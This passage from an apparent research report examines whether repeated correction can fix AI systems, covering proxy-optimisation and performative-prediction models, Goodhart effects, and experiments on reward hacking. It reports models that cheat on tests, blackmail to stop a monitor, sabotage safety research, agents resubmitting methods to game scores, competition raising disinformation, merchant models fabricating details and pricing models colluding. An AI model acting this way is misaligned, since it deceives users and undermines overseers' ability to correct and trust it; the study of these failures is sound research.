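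The objection is a fair one against the production web, in which people complain, sue and appeal to governments but never form a lasting movement. But organised resistance can still fail to correct the system, and Jedlička himself says that the direct impact of the machine-breaking was often short-lived. He also expects some people to organise in defence of AI, because workers, suppliers and investors who depend on it would have good reason to. These people would oppose reform even if every AI system were indifferent to it, and Christiano's account mostly lacks such human opposition.

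Jedlička criticises Kulveit and colleagues for assuming much the same outcome everywhere, although Europe, China and the United States have very different institutions. Europe's stronger social protection, for example, might soften the loss of jobs. Such differences could help people correct mistakes, because voters in one country could see that another had avoided them. In Critch's story, however, differences between countries defeat regulation, because companies favour the places with the loosest rules. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether a strict country can keep its customers and its security while companies leave.

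### A coherent path and its probability

The production web is a coherent scenario in which a society wants to stop something, tries repeatedly and fails, although no one company or AI system is responsible for the result. This rebuts the view that disaster requires a single villain. Critch's variants change the order of events and the roles of the banks but keep competition strong throughout, so they illustrate what he means by robustness without testing it.

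The probability of the whole path depends on how likely each attempt to intervene is to fail. The stories don't include these probabilities, so the figures here are only illustrative. If the six attempts in the table were independent and each had an 80 per cent chance of failing, all six would fail about 26 per cent of the time. At 50 per cent each, all six would fail less than 2 per cent of the time. The attempts are probably not independent, since the same competition undermines several of them, and this raises the chance that they all fail. Other routes might lead to the same outcome, which would make it more likely still.

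The participants' estimates vary widely. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the disempowerment paper, has estimated a 70 to 80 per cent chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100. Davidson guessed that the disempowerment of everyone, even with alignment solved, was about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. In 2021 Critch estimated at least a 10 per cent chance that competing cultures would loosen control over AI until humanity died out, and at most about a 3 per cent chance of a takeover by a single power. Both figures had fallen significantly in about three years, because AI researchers had begun to discuss the dangers more openly and governments were pressing to regulate the industry.

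## Mathematical models and simulations of repeated correction

No society has yet tried to correct millions of capable AI systems, so estimates of how often it would succeed are largely guesses. Mathematical models can identify conditions under which repeated correction works, but they cannot replace those guesses. Much depends on how fast optimisers change the world compared with how fast people can respond, and on how strongly each new rule changes the evidence people rely on.

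### A proxy that omits part of the goal

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who can change the world only through a robot. Her utility *U* rises with each of *L* attributes of the world, but she can include only *J* < *L* of them in the robot's proxy objective. Each attribute has a minimum value, and limited resources prevent them all from being high at once. The robot increases its proxy step by step for as long as it can.

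One example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of these four values, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 3 each and the other two at 6 each (these starting values are invented), and that nothing can fall below 0.

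| | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy is a good guide up to the midpoint. After that, each further gain in revenue is worth less than the diversity and well-being lost to achieve it. The system continues until both omitted attributes reach their minimum, because while any diversity remains, it can give up a little and use the freed attention to earn more. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that whenever this kind of optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum.

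The paper's main theorem gives two conditions under which optimising a fixed proxy does unlimited harm. The first is that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This is typically so when the more there is of an attribute, the less a further increase matters relative to the resources it takes. The second is that at least one attribute omitted from the proxy can fall far enough. When both hold, optimising the proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level, whichever attributes the proxy includes and whatever method the robot uses.

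Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, finds this condition both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because a high floor can prevent a loss even when the condition holds. In his example, the world's value is the sum of its happiness and beauty, and the proxy counts only happiness. Optimisation ends with happiness at about 4.25 and beauty at 0. That is a loss for a world that started with 3 of each but a small gain for one that started with 2 of each, although the theorem's condition holds in both cases. The condition is too strong because it excludes every world with a limit to how bad things can get, and proxies can obviously fail in those worlds too.

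Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some feature that the proxy omits is above its minimum today, and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. Under this condition, pursuing a fixed proxy to the end leaves people worse off than doing nothing. Suppose a university department maximises its number of publications. If any number of wholly insignificant papers would be worse than its present output, the department will eventually regret its target. Neth's condition is easier to judge than the original one, since it mainly requires people to ask whether they would accept a world with none of what they left out. But it concerns only the long run and doesn't predict when the harm will start.

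### Changing the proxy in time

These results apply when nobody revises the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell next let the person inspect the world at regular intervals, when she can keep the proxy, replace it or switch the robot off. If the robot can waste resources, switching it off immediately gives her the best result she can guarantee, because it might destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a trivial gain in the proxy. They therefore assume an efficient robot, which reduces an omitted attribute only to increase those in the proxy.

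To choose the proxy, she needs to know each attribute's *sensitivity*,

(∂*U*/∂*s*<sub>*i*</sub>) / (∂*C*/∂*s*<sub>*i*</sub>),

where *s*<sub>*i*</sub> is the level of attribute *i* and *C* measures the resources in use. Sensitivity is roughly the utility she would gain by spending a little more on that attribute. If her proxy contains the *J* most sensitive attributes, then any gain in the proxy is also a gain in utility, as long as the world stays close to its present state.

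In the recommendation example, an attribute's sensitivity is 1 divided by twice its level. Revenue and engagement start with sensitivities of 1/6, and diversity and well-being with 1/12, so the designers chose the right initial proxy. At the midpoint all four are equal and the designers should stop. If they check a little late, when revenue and engagement have reached 6, diversity and well-being will have fallen to about 3.7 and utility to 19.5. Diversity and well-being are now the more sensitive pair, and a proxy made of them will repair the damage. If the designers check only after the system has finished, utility will already have fallen to 14.1.

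Success therefore depends on how far the robot can move between inspections. If it moves at most *v* per day and inspections are *δ* days apart, that distance is at most *vδ*. The person can guarantee improvement if the proxy remains sound over the whole distance. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe this as a requirement that the robot not change the world too quickly for people to react, and add that it must not hinder people from adjusting the proxy. Christiano expects both conditions to fail, the first when systems outgrow human understanding and the second when they oppose repair.

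They also describe a method that reaches the best possible state. The person always names the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot leaves all the others untouched. Neth objects that the person would have to be able to measure every attribute and how much each one currently matters, which amounts to measuring true utility and would leave little need for a proxy.

He suggests a less demanding approach, which he calls "chill optimization". People optimise the best proxy they can devise, stop when things start to get worse, and try to build a better one. They need to know only whether life is getting better or worse. Even that can be hard, because some harms appear late and things can get worse for unrelated reasons, such as a natural disaster. The approach also requires a system that lets people switch it off.

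### One robot or many

The proof that updating works has one person, one robot and one set of values. With many optimisers, several of its assumptions fail together.

If a hundred firms each push the world in the same direction at a pace that a regulator could handle, together they move it a hundred times as fast, and she has to inspect a hundred times as often. Competition can also waste resources, as when the research groups in Manheim's toy model outbid each other for the same equipment. Optimisers that are each efficient may therefore be inefficient as a group, and the only guaranteed protection against an inefficient group is to switch everything off. But an off switch stops only one firm, and its rivals may take over its customers.

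The regulator may also struggle to tell which proxy to change. If diversity declines across ten video platforms that copy each other's successes, the regulator can't tell from the decline alone which platform caused it. And the optimisers' owners may value different things, so they can disagree about which attribute is now neglected.

The existing proof that updating succeeds no longer applies when there are many optimisers, though this does not prove that updating must fail. Neth likewise notes that strategic interaction and adversarial agents lie outside the model.

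### Rules that change their own evidence

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the person sees the true state of the world each time she revises the proxy. Real regulators usually see data that their last rule helped to produce. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. In the paper's example, a bank expects a borrower to default and so charges more interest, which makes a default more likely.

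Suppose a regulator sets a minimum service score for firms, and each year sets next year's minimum to this year's average score. Firms respond to the minimum, so the average is 10 plus *e* times the current minimum, where *e* is how many points the average rises when the minimum rises by one point.

If *e* is 0.5, the threshold rises from 0 to 10, 15 and 17.5, and eventually settles at 20. If *e* is 1.2, it rises from 0 to 10, 22 and 36.4, and keeps rising. Each change in the threshold causes another change *e* times as large the following year. The changes die out when *e* is below 1 and grow when it is above 1, so the same method can succeed or fail depending on how strongly firms respond.

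Perdomo and colleagues generalise this. Let *θ* be a rule, such as a threshold or the settings of a predictive model, and let *D*(*θ*) be the distribution of data that results from using it. A loss function gives a penalty for how badly a rule fits the data. In each round, the rule-maker adopts the rule with the lowest average loss on the data that the previous rule produced. They prove that this process settles on a single rule if

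*ε* < *γ*/*β*.

- *ε* is the sensitivity of the data, the most that their distribution can move when the rule changes by one unit.
- *γ* is the minimum curvature of the loss. When it is large, one rule is clearly the best, and a small change in the data does not move it far.
- *β* is the fastest rate at which the slope of the loss can change as the rule or the data change. When it is large, a small shift in the data can move the best rule a long way.

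After each round, the distance to the final rule is at most *εβ*/*γ* times its previous value. In the threshold example, the average is the rule that minimises the squared error (*y* − *θ*)², where *y* is a firm's score. For this loss, *γ* and *β* are both 2, so the condition becomes *e* < 1, which matches the figures.

A rule can still settle when the condition fails. Perdomo and colleagues construct examples in which the process then runs for ever, but they prove only that this can happen. They also simulated a lender that scores 18,357 people from a real data set. Applicants could alter three of ten features, such as their number of open credit lines, to look safer, but this did not affect whether they repaid. Retraining settled within a few rounds when the features were hard to alter, and never settled when they were easy to alter. A method that adjusts the scoring rule only slightly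 each time settled in some cases, although none of them met the condition that would guarantee it. The borrowers' records were real but their responses were assumed, so the simulation does not measure how sensitive real applicants are.

Later research has looked for better ways to revise rules. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) gives conditions under which the retraining of neural networks settles, and a case in which it swings between two values for ever. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024), Khorsandi, Gupta, Mofakhami and their co-authors let each round use data from earlier rounds as well as the latest, and prove that this settles on a stable rule for a wider class of problems.

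In the threshold example, older data can help when a higher threshold discourages firms so badly that *e* is −1.2. Without it, the regulator's threshold goes from 0 to 10, then to −2, 12.4 and −4.9, in growing swings. If she pools the last two years of scores, the swings die away and the threshold settles at about 4.5. When *e* is 1.2, pooling only slows the threshold's climb, because the older scores are lower but still rising. Stopping the climb requires something that makes firms respond less.

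### Why a settled rule can be a bad one

Once a rule has settled, the data it produces give its maker no reason to change it. Perdomo and colleagues call such a rule *performatively stable*. With *e* at 0.5, the regulator's threshold of 20 matches the average score exactly, so she might reasonably conclude that her reform has worked, even if only 10 of those points reflect good service and the rest come from firms choosing which customers to survey.

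A stable rule may not be the most accurate one available. Perdomo and colleagues describe a forecaster whose predictions influence a biased coin. In one version of their example, the chance of heads for one type of coin is 0.7 plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 0.5. A forecast of 0.75 is stable, because the chance of heads is then also 0.75. A forecast of 0.83 is too high, because it raises the chance only to about 0.77. But its average squared error is slightly lower, at 0.183 against 0.188, because the coin has become more predictable.

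"Performative Prediction" shows that the stable rule and the most accurate rule are close together when the data respond only weakly to the rule in use. This is useful to forecasters but less comforting to the people their predictions affect, because both rules are judged by their prediction errors. A lender can make excellent predictions about borrowers whom its own interest rates have ruined.

### How large the errors can get

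People who correct a system by trial and error have to pick the repair that looks best on their measure from many candidates. Whether being very selective helps depends on the tail of the measure's errors, meaning how common very large errors are. El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi and Lê-Nguyên Hoang found in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that strong selection does little harm when the errors are normally distributed, but backfires when they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's.

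If the errors are exponentially distributed and the goal has an upper limit, stronger selection eventually stops helping, because beyond some point a higher score carries no more information about the goal. If the errors and the goal both follow power laws and the goal has the thicker tail, the measure becomes more reliable as selection gets stronger, because a very high score then usually comes from an option that does very well on the goal.

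Thick-tailed errors do harm because, among the repairs that qualify, the useless ones tend to score higher than the good ones. Suppose a repair must score at least 4 to qualify. A good repair, worth 1, needs an error of at least 3, while a useless repair, worth 0, needs an error of at least 4. Under a power law, errors that exceed a higher threshold tend to exceed it by more. With one of the tails studied, good repairs that qualify would score 2 above the minimum on average, and useless ones 2.7 above it. With exponential errors, both would exceed the minimum by the same average amount.

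Even a measure that tracks the goal closely may be unsafe for narrow selection. As a rough rule for thick-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest selecting no more narrowly than the top 14 per cent when the measure has a correlation of 0.99 with the goal. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

How bad the harm gets depends partly on how the error relates to the goal. When the goal has a limited range and the error is independent of it, extreme selection loses the gains from moderate selection and ends up no better than choosing at random. Results can get worse without limit only if the worst options have the thickest error tails. Some repairs may fit this pattern. For example, a patch that corrupts a survey of crime victims harms the city and may also produce a much larger error than an honest patch could.

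El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that feedback between an algorithm and its users can thicken the tails. They simulated a recommender whose designers test it on a model of a user but underestimate how quickly the user's tastes adapt to what the recommender shows. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, test scores had a correlation of 0.8 with true satisfaction. The best algorithm by true satisfaction scored 56,539 on that measure. The algorithm with the highest test score, 61,099, scored 986 on true satisfaction. The simulation shows that a test can rank most candidates sensibly and still select one that performs very badly, but El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer it as an illustration and say it is not compelling evidence about real systems.

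### Stopping before the harm begins

If a proxy helps at first and harms later, people could stop optimising it before the harm begins. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) worked out when to stop in reinforcement learning, which trains an AI system by rewarding some of its actions. They trained agents on proxies in small artificial worlds, such as grids and branching trees, while varying how much the proxy differed from the true reward and how hard they optimised it. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell.

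Geometry can explain why optimising a proxy may first raise the true reward and then lower it. All the ways an agent could behave form a solid with many flat faces, and each reward function points in some direction through it. If the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, the first steps of training improve both. When training reaches a face, it can only move along that face in whichever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward. The harder people optimise the proxy, the more faces training is likely to reach.

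If people know that the true reward is at most an angle *θ* from the proxy, they should stop optimising when the proxy's gain per step falls below sin *θ* times the steepest possible gain, because going further could reduce the true reward. For an angle of 30 degrees, the threshold is half the steepest possible gain. Until then, each step still increases the reward under every function within 30 degrees of the proxy, so they don't need to know which function is the true one.

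The rule prevented a fall in true reward in every experiment. But because it guards against the worst true reward that the angle allows, the agents lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. If people underestimate the angle, the outcome can be as bad as if they had never stopped. Karwowski and colleagues suggest that experts could judge a sample of behaviour to estimate the angle, which works only where experts can still recognise good behaviour.

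Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers can never fully specify what they want, and that training never produces a system that perfectly satisfies even the objective they did specify. Without a mathematical description of these gaps, developers cannot tell which ones will become harmful under optimisation pressure, so they cannot predict the point at which further optimisation causes harm. The paper concludes that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimisation.

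This is a strong argument against relying on a precisely timed stop. But a stopping rule needs only a bound, and people can choose a cautious one if they are willing to accept worse performance. How much worse matters when developers compete. A company that gives up 40 per cent of its system's performance for safety will probably lose customers to one that gives up nothing, as Critch's example of the boards of directors suggests. Early stopping is therefore more promising as a rule that binds every developer than as one that each adopts alone.

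### Delay and the beer game

All these methods of correction become harder when evidence arrives late. In *Learning in and about Complex Systems* (1994), Sterman describes learning as a loop in which people act, see the result, and revise both their decisions and their understanding of the world. Delays reduce the number of times they can complete the loop. An official whose reforms take five years to show results will see only about four results in a twenty-year career, and other events will have affected each of them.

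Delay can also make a good correction cause trouble. Suppose an official tries to keep an error at zero by subtracting, each month, the whole error shown in her latest figures. If the figures are current, an error of 10 disappears in a month. If they are a month old, the error repeats the cycle 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0 indefinitely. If they are two months old, the swings grow. Smaller corrections can steady the system. With figures a month old, subtracting half the reported error gives 10, 10, 5, 0, −2.5, and the swings fade away.

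The largest share of the error that a reformer can safely remove each month is just under 100 per cent when her figures are one month old, about 62 per cent when they are two months old and about 45 per cent when they are three months old. Delay therefore makes large corrections the most dangerous. A reformer who sees a big problem and little response may keep adding to her reform before the effects of earlier rounds appear.

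Sterman's *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1989) reports an experiment on how people cope with this, using a board game called the beer distribution game. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they fill orders from the player below them and place orders with the player above. An order usually takes at least four weeks to arrive. Each week, a case of beer in stock costs 50 cents and a case owed to a customer costs a dollar. The players try to minimise the team's total costs, but they may not talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

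Customers buy four cases of beer a week until the fifth week, when they begin to buy eight, and their demand never changes again. In the 11 games that Sterman analysed, with 44 players, this single increase led to large swings in orders and stocks. Stocks ran out, players ordered more and more, and then the beer arrived all at once. Factory orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week, so an increase of four cases at the shop became an increase of 28 at the brewery. The teams' costs averaged $2,028, whereas a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings would have cost $204.

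Sterman fitted a formula to the players' decisions and found that, on average, they allowed for only about a third of the beer they had ordered but not yet received. When asked afterwards about customer demand, most players guessed that it had gone up and down, so they blamed customers for a cycle they had created themselves.

Every player in the game wants the team to succeed, so nobody gains by defeating anyone's correction. By the distinction drawn earlier, most of the loss comes from badly designed corrections, although each player also has to cope with the others' reactions. A government could easily mistake such a failure for resistance. If it doubled an incentive every year because the results had not yet appeared, and then got far too much of what it paid for, it might accuse the recipients of gaming the scheme. The game makes correction harder than it needs to be because the players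 can't share information, so a regulator who publishes her plans and collects timely data should do better.

### What changes when somebody fights back

In the models, adaptation alone can defeat repeated correction, though it does not always do so. Hardly any of the models include opposition to correction. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot accepts each new proxy, stops when the person switches it off, and never takes into account that its present proxy will soon be replaced. Perdomo and colleagues assume that a given rule always produces the same data, however often people have used it. The firms and borrowers in their model can game a threshold, but they cannot use their gains to campaign for its abolition.

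That assumption also leaves out learning. In the threshold example, firms might find cheaper tricks each year, as they do on a proxy treadmill, and *e* would rise. The threshold would settle at 20 if *e* were 0.5, at 50 if it were 0.8 and at 100 if it were 0.9. If *e* rose above 1, the threshold would not settle. A regulator's method of refining the rule could therefore work for years and then fail, even if she never changed it.

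Maier and colleagues argue that oversight removes some of the actions by which a system could score highly, so strong optimisation favours systems that resist oversight. They assume that capable agents with very different goals will tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying in operation. The argument includes no rate at which resistance should grow, and no such rate can be derived from the equations for omitted attributes or heavy tails.

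Even slight opposition could change the results considerably. When *e* is 0.5, the regulator needs seven annual revisions to bring her threshold within 1 per cent of its final value. Suppose that before each revision, lobbyists have a 10 per cent chance of permanently ending her power to revise it. She would then complete all seven only about 48 per cent of the time, even though firms respond to the threshold as before.

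## Experiments that try to correct trained AI systems

The mathematical models either leave opposition out or assume it, as with the lobbyists' 10 per cent chance. In experiments on trained AI systems, researchers can look for it. They let a system optimise a proxy, then change its training, instructions or rewards, and measure what it does next. Most of the recent experiments use language models, the programs behind chatbots, which can also write code, send emails and set prices.

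Early work mostly measured the damage and did little to repair it. For *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, in 2022, researchers let a "gold-standard" model stand in for human judges and optimised systems against an imitation of it. As training moved a system away from its original behaviour, the true score rose and then declined, a pattern that *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) takes as its starting point. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same curve to systems that learn from preferences without a separate scoring model:

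*R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*).

Here *R* is the true score, *d* measures how far the system's behaviour has moved, and *α* and *β* are constants that depend on the model and its data. If *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.5, the score peaks when *d* is about 2.7, and the gain is gone when *d* reaches 7.4.

The 2024 experiments also tried to correct the tendency of these systems to drift towards long answers, by adding an adjustment for length to the training objective. The adjustment changed how much quality a system gained for a given amount of change from its starting point, but it did not stop the decline in quality and may have made it worse. Like the removal of ECDL, it addressed one known exploit without removing the pressure to exploit the proxy.

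### When cheating spreads

*Reward hacking* means that an AI system raises its training score in a way its designers did not intend. For example, if developers reward a model whenever its code passes a set of tests, the model may learn to pass the tests without solving the problem.

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported that models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious users, sabotage safety research and try to subvert oversight (summarised in *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny, 2026). The cheating itself was an ordinary proxy failure, since the training had rewarded the models only for passing tests. Researchers call the spread from a narrow fault to broad misbehaviour *emergent misalignment*.

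The Anthropic team tried several corrections. The most reliable, *inoculation prompting*, changed only the instructions that the model saw during training. When these instructions presented exploiting the tests as acceptable, the model still exploited them, but the misbehaviour did not spread, probably because the model no longer learned to associate its cheating with being a bad assistant. Ordinary safety training afterwards, based on human ratings of the model's answers, worked only partly. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) note in *Conditional misalignment* that the model was still misaligned in some contexts after this training.

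Jose and Stastny rebuilt the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an openly available model. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests and hinted at ways to cheat. Models that learned to cheat were doing so almost every time by the end of training. The researchers then measured misalignment with an automated audit and two staged situations. In one, a company is about to install a monitor that can detect misalignment, and the model has information it could use for blackmail. In the other, the model works as a trading assistant and could fabricate evidence that a human manager broke the rules. It will gain influence if the firm catches one more manager doing so.

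Misalignment rose as the models learned to cheat. Inoculated models also cheated, but their misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that had never learned to. Fixing the tests so that cheating no longer worked also kept misalignment low. *Countdown-Code* (2026) provides smaller-scale evidence for inoculation. Two Qwen models exploited a loophole almost every time when an extra sentence in the training prompt encouraged it, and hardly ever after the researchers removed the sentence. But Jose and Stastny also report that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation in another replication. Inoculation has worked in most published tests, but nobody has fully explained why.

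Inoculation requires the developer to control the training. Jose and Stastny asked whether a developer could instead protect a model before training that the developer might not control. They trained Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and patch weaknesses. When they questioned the model, the training seemed to have worked. Its answers were favourable to reward hacking, even under hostile questioning, and to its own cheating.

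The researchers then had the model work on the flawed programming problems. Its misalignment scores, where higher is worse, ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had cheated without any protection. The documents had therefore made the misalignment worse, and the model was also quicker to learn to cheat. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened an association between reward hacking and misalignment that the model already had. The technique did work when they used it to associate reward hacking with new ethical opinions, so it may be better at adding associations than at overriding old ones. This report classes the result as a badly designed correction, not as resistance by the model.

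The staged blackmail meets the test for opposition proposed earlier, because stopping a monitor this way helps a model only by weakening oversight. Apparently, a system that begins by adapting to a faulty score can become more willing to oppose its overseers, although no one trained it to. This is the most direct experimental support for Christiano's claim about opposition, but it has limits. The experimenters wrote the scene and supplied the compromising information. Some of the models trained on documents tried to disrupt the monitor before they had seen any programming problems. No model obstructed the researchers' actual corrections, which went ahead because the researchers wrote the prompts and controlled the model. But Jose and Stastny expect that more capable models may resist retraining.

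### Faults that return outside the test

A correction can also appear to succeed because of the questions used to test it. Dubiński and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on harmful material, then applied fixes that other researchers had proposed. They tested the models first with the standard questions for detecting emergent misalignment, and then with the same questions altered slightly to resemble the harmful material.

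One experiment trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which a fifth were fish recipes containing poison and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model then gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, including one from a user bored on a road trip. When the user was bored on a fishing trip instead, 8.7 per cent of the answers were misaligned.

Another experiment mixed insecure computer code with ordinary helpful conversation in the training data. Even when 90 per cent of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time. When told to format its answers as code, it gave misaligned answers 25 per cent of the time. For GPT-4.1, the corresponding rates were at most 2.1 per cent and about 43 per cent. Retraining on 10,000 examples of good behaviour after the insecure code produced the same pattern, with clean results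 on the standard questions but misalignment when the prompt contained programming cues.

After inoculation, too, misalignment could return when a prompt had a similar form to the inoculating sentence, even if it meant the opposite. The effect was weaker, though still present, when a model learned from its own outputs, which is probably closer to Anthropic's practice.

The fixes still often removed misalignment from ordinary conversation and reduced it even where the cues were present. But the standard questions are themselves a proxy, and a developer who tried one fix after another until the system passed them might have stopped at any of these fixes. Training a system against a monitor carries a similar risk, since it can hide a fault without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues knew which cues to test because they had chosen the harmful data, but a developer who does not know what went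 wrong in training would not know which to test.

### Automating the search for repairs

Christiano expected people to resort to trial and error once they could no longer work out repairs themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents do the trial and error. Teams of five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to correct one fault at a time in a much smaller model. The ten faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes), leaking private information and reward hacking. Each agent read the literature and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour and submitted it for scoring. The agents repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

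The score came from three to five benchmarks for each fault. For each benchmark, a separate program calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

A model that rose from 0.4 to 0.7, with 1 as a perfect score, would therefore get 0.5, the share of the possible improvement it achieved. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, calculated by multiplying the n shares together and taking the nth root. A method that achieved 0.6 on two benchmarks and 0 on a third would get 0 overall, although its ordinary average would be 0.4, so agents could not succeed by excelling on one benchmark and neglecting another. The scoring program also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

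Chen and colleagues then checked the results against measures that the agents had not been optimising. On a benchmark that the agents never saw, the highest-scoring method beat the untrained model for all ten faults. There was also improvement in almost every comparison using Petri, a program that probes a model through open-ended conversations. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But when the agents had only one benchmark to optimise, the improvement did not generalise. This supports the suggestion, which John and colleagues took up, that relying on a single proxy promotes failure.

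The agents also did well compared with people. Chen and colleagues gave 28 researchers with experience in AI safety up to eight hours each to propose a method. The agents overtook the best human proposal after searching for an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, which inflates it. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

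Some agents exploited the score they were supposed to improve. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4 per cent, as cheating. In 26 of these cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the flagged methods was among the reported repairs, but Chen and colleagues point out that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

These results count against the simplest version of Christiano's argument. An automated search pursued a measurable target, and its repairs also passed checks that were not part of that target. But success was more likely because Chen and colleagues chose the faults partly for their good existing benchmarks, whereas Christiano's fifth premise causes trouble where such measures do not exist. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research is like this, consisting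 of vague tasks that are hard to supervise. Automated research on these tasks could look compelling yet contain errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then be confident that they had fixed a system when they had not, even if no agent had sabotaged the work.

In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data and got the model to 65 per cent on a Petri audit, close to the released model's 72 per cent. Petri had been good evidence in the earlier experiments because it played no part in the search. Here the search optimised the Petri score, so the score was no longer an independent check on the repair.

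The trials also lasted only half an hour, and some faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days. If each result takes days, a search can try far fewer repairs. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will therefore improve more slowly than other abilities, for which feedback comes sooner. They also did not test whether their repairs would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

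### Competition under an instruction to be truthful

The experiments so far correct one model at a time. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied models that compete for an audience. They had two small open models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. Simulated customers, voters and readers compared two versions of each message. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning versions and, in one variant, also on the audience's comments. The proxy was audience approval, and the safeguard was an instruction to remain truthful.

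Training made the models more successful. For instance, the trained Qwen's posts beat the untrained Qwen's about 57.5 per cent of the time. Results were similar when people judged the messages, though they judged only Llama's sales pitches. They chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases. El and Zou used another model to look for faults in the messages. The table gives the percentage of messages with each fault before training and after training that included the audience's comments.

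| Task and fault | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Social media: encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Training that rewarded popularity raised nine of the ten rates despite the instruction to be truthful, although the checking model still detected no disinformation in most messages. The best-known figure from the study, a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation on social media, is Qwen's increase from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent. On the same task, Llama's disinformation fell by more than a quarter while its popularity grew, so gaining popularity does not always require more disinformation.

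The link between winning and lying is also weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The summary pairs a 4.9 per cent gain in votes with a 22.3 per cent rise in disinformation, but the detailed results show that these figures come from different models, Llama and Qwen respectively. In the sales task, Qwen misrepresented products more often after training, but its sales barely rose.

El and Zou's main results compare models before and after training, with the instruction in place throughout, so they cannot show how much worse the models would have been without it. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) compares models with and without instructions to be honest. In its experiments, language models act as merchants under pressure to win sales or beat a rival. Without an honesty instruction, they fabricated details of their goods in 82 to 99 per cent of cases under pressure to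 win sales and 65 to 88 per cent under pressure to beat a rival. Fabrication remained common under six wordings of the instruction, including a polite request, a strict order, an ethical appeal and a checklist, at 43 to 93 per cent and 52 to 83 per cent respectively.

The only wording that made a substantial difference was a warning about how lying would damage the merchant's reputation. When the models were under pressure to win sales, it reduced fabrication to 48 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini and 43 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but left two other models at 81 and 72 per cent. Even the lowest rate is bad for customers, but the result suggests that the threat of a penalty reduces fabrication more than an appeal to honesty does.

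### Written rules and enforced penalties

Markets are a good place to test that suggestion because economists can calculate what competitive firms would charge. Fish and colleagues had two language models set prices for rival firms over 300 rounds. The models could not communicate and were not told to collude, yet their prices settled above the competitive level. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and then tried three corrections.

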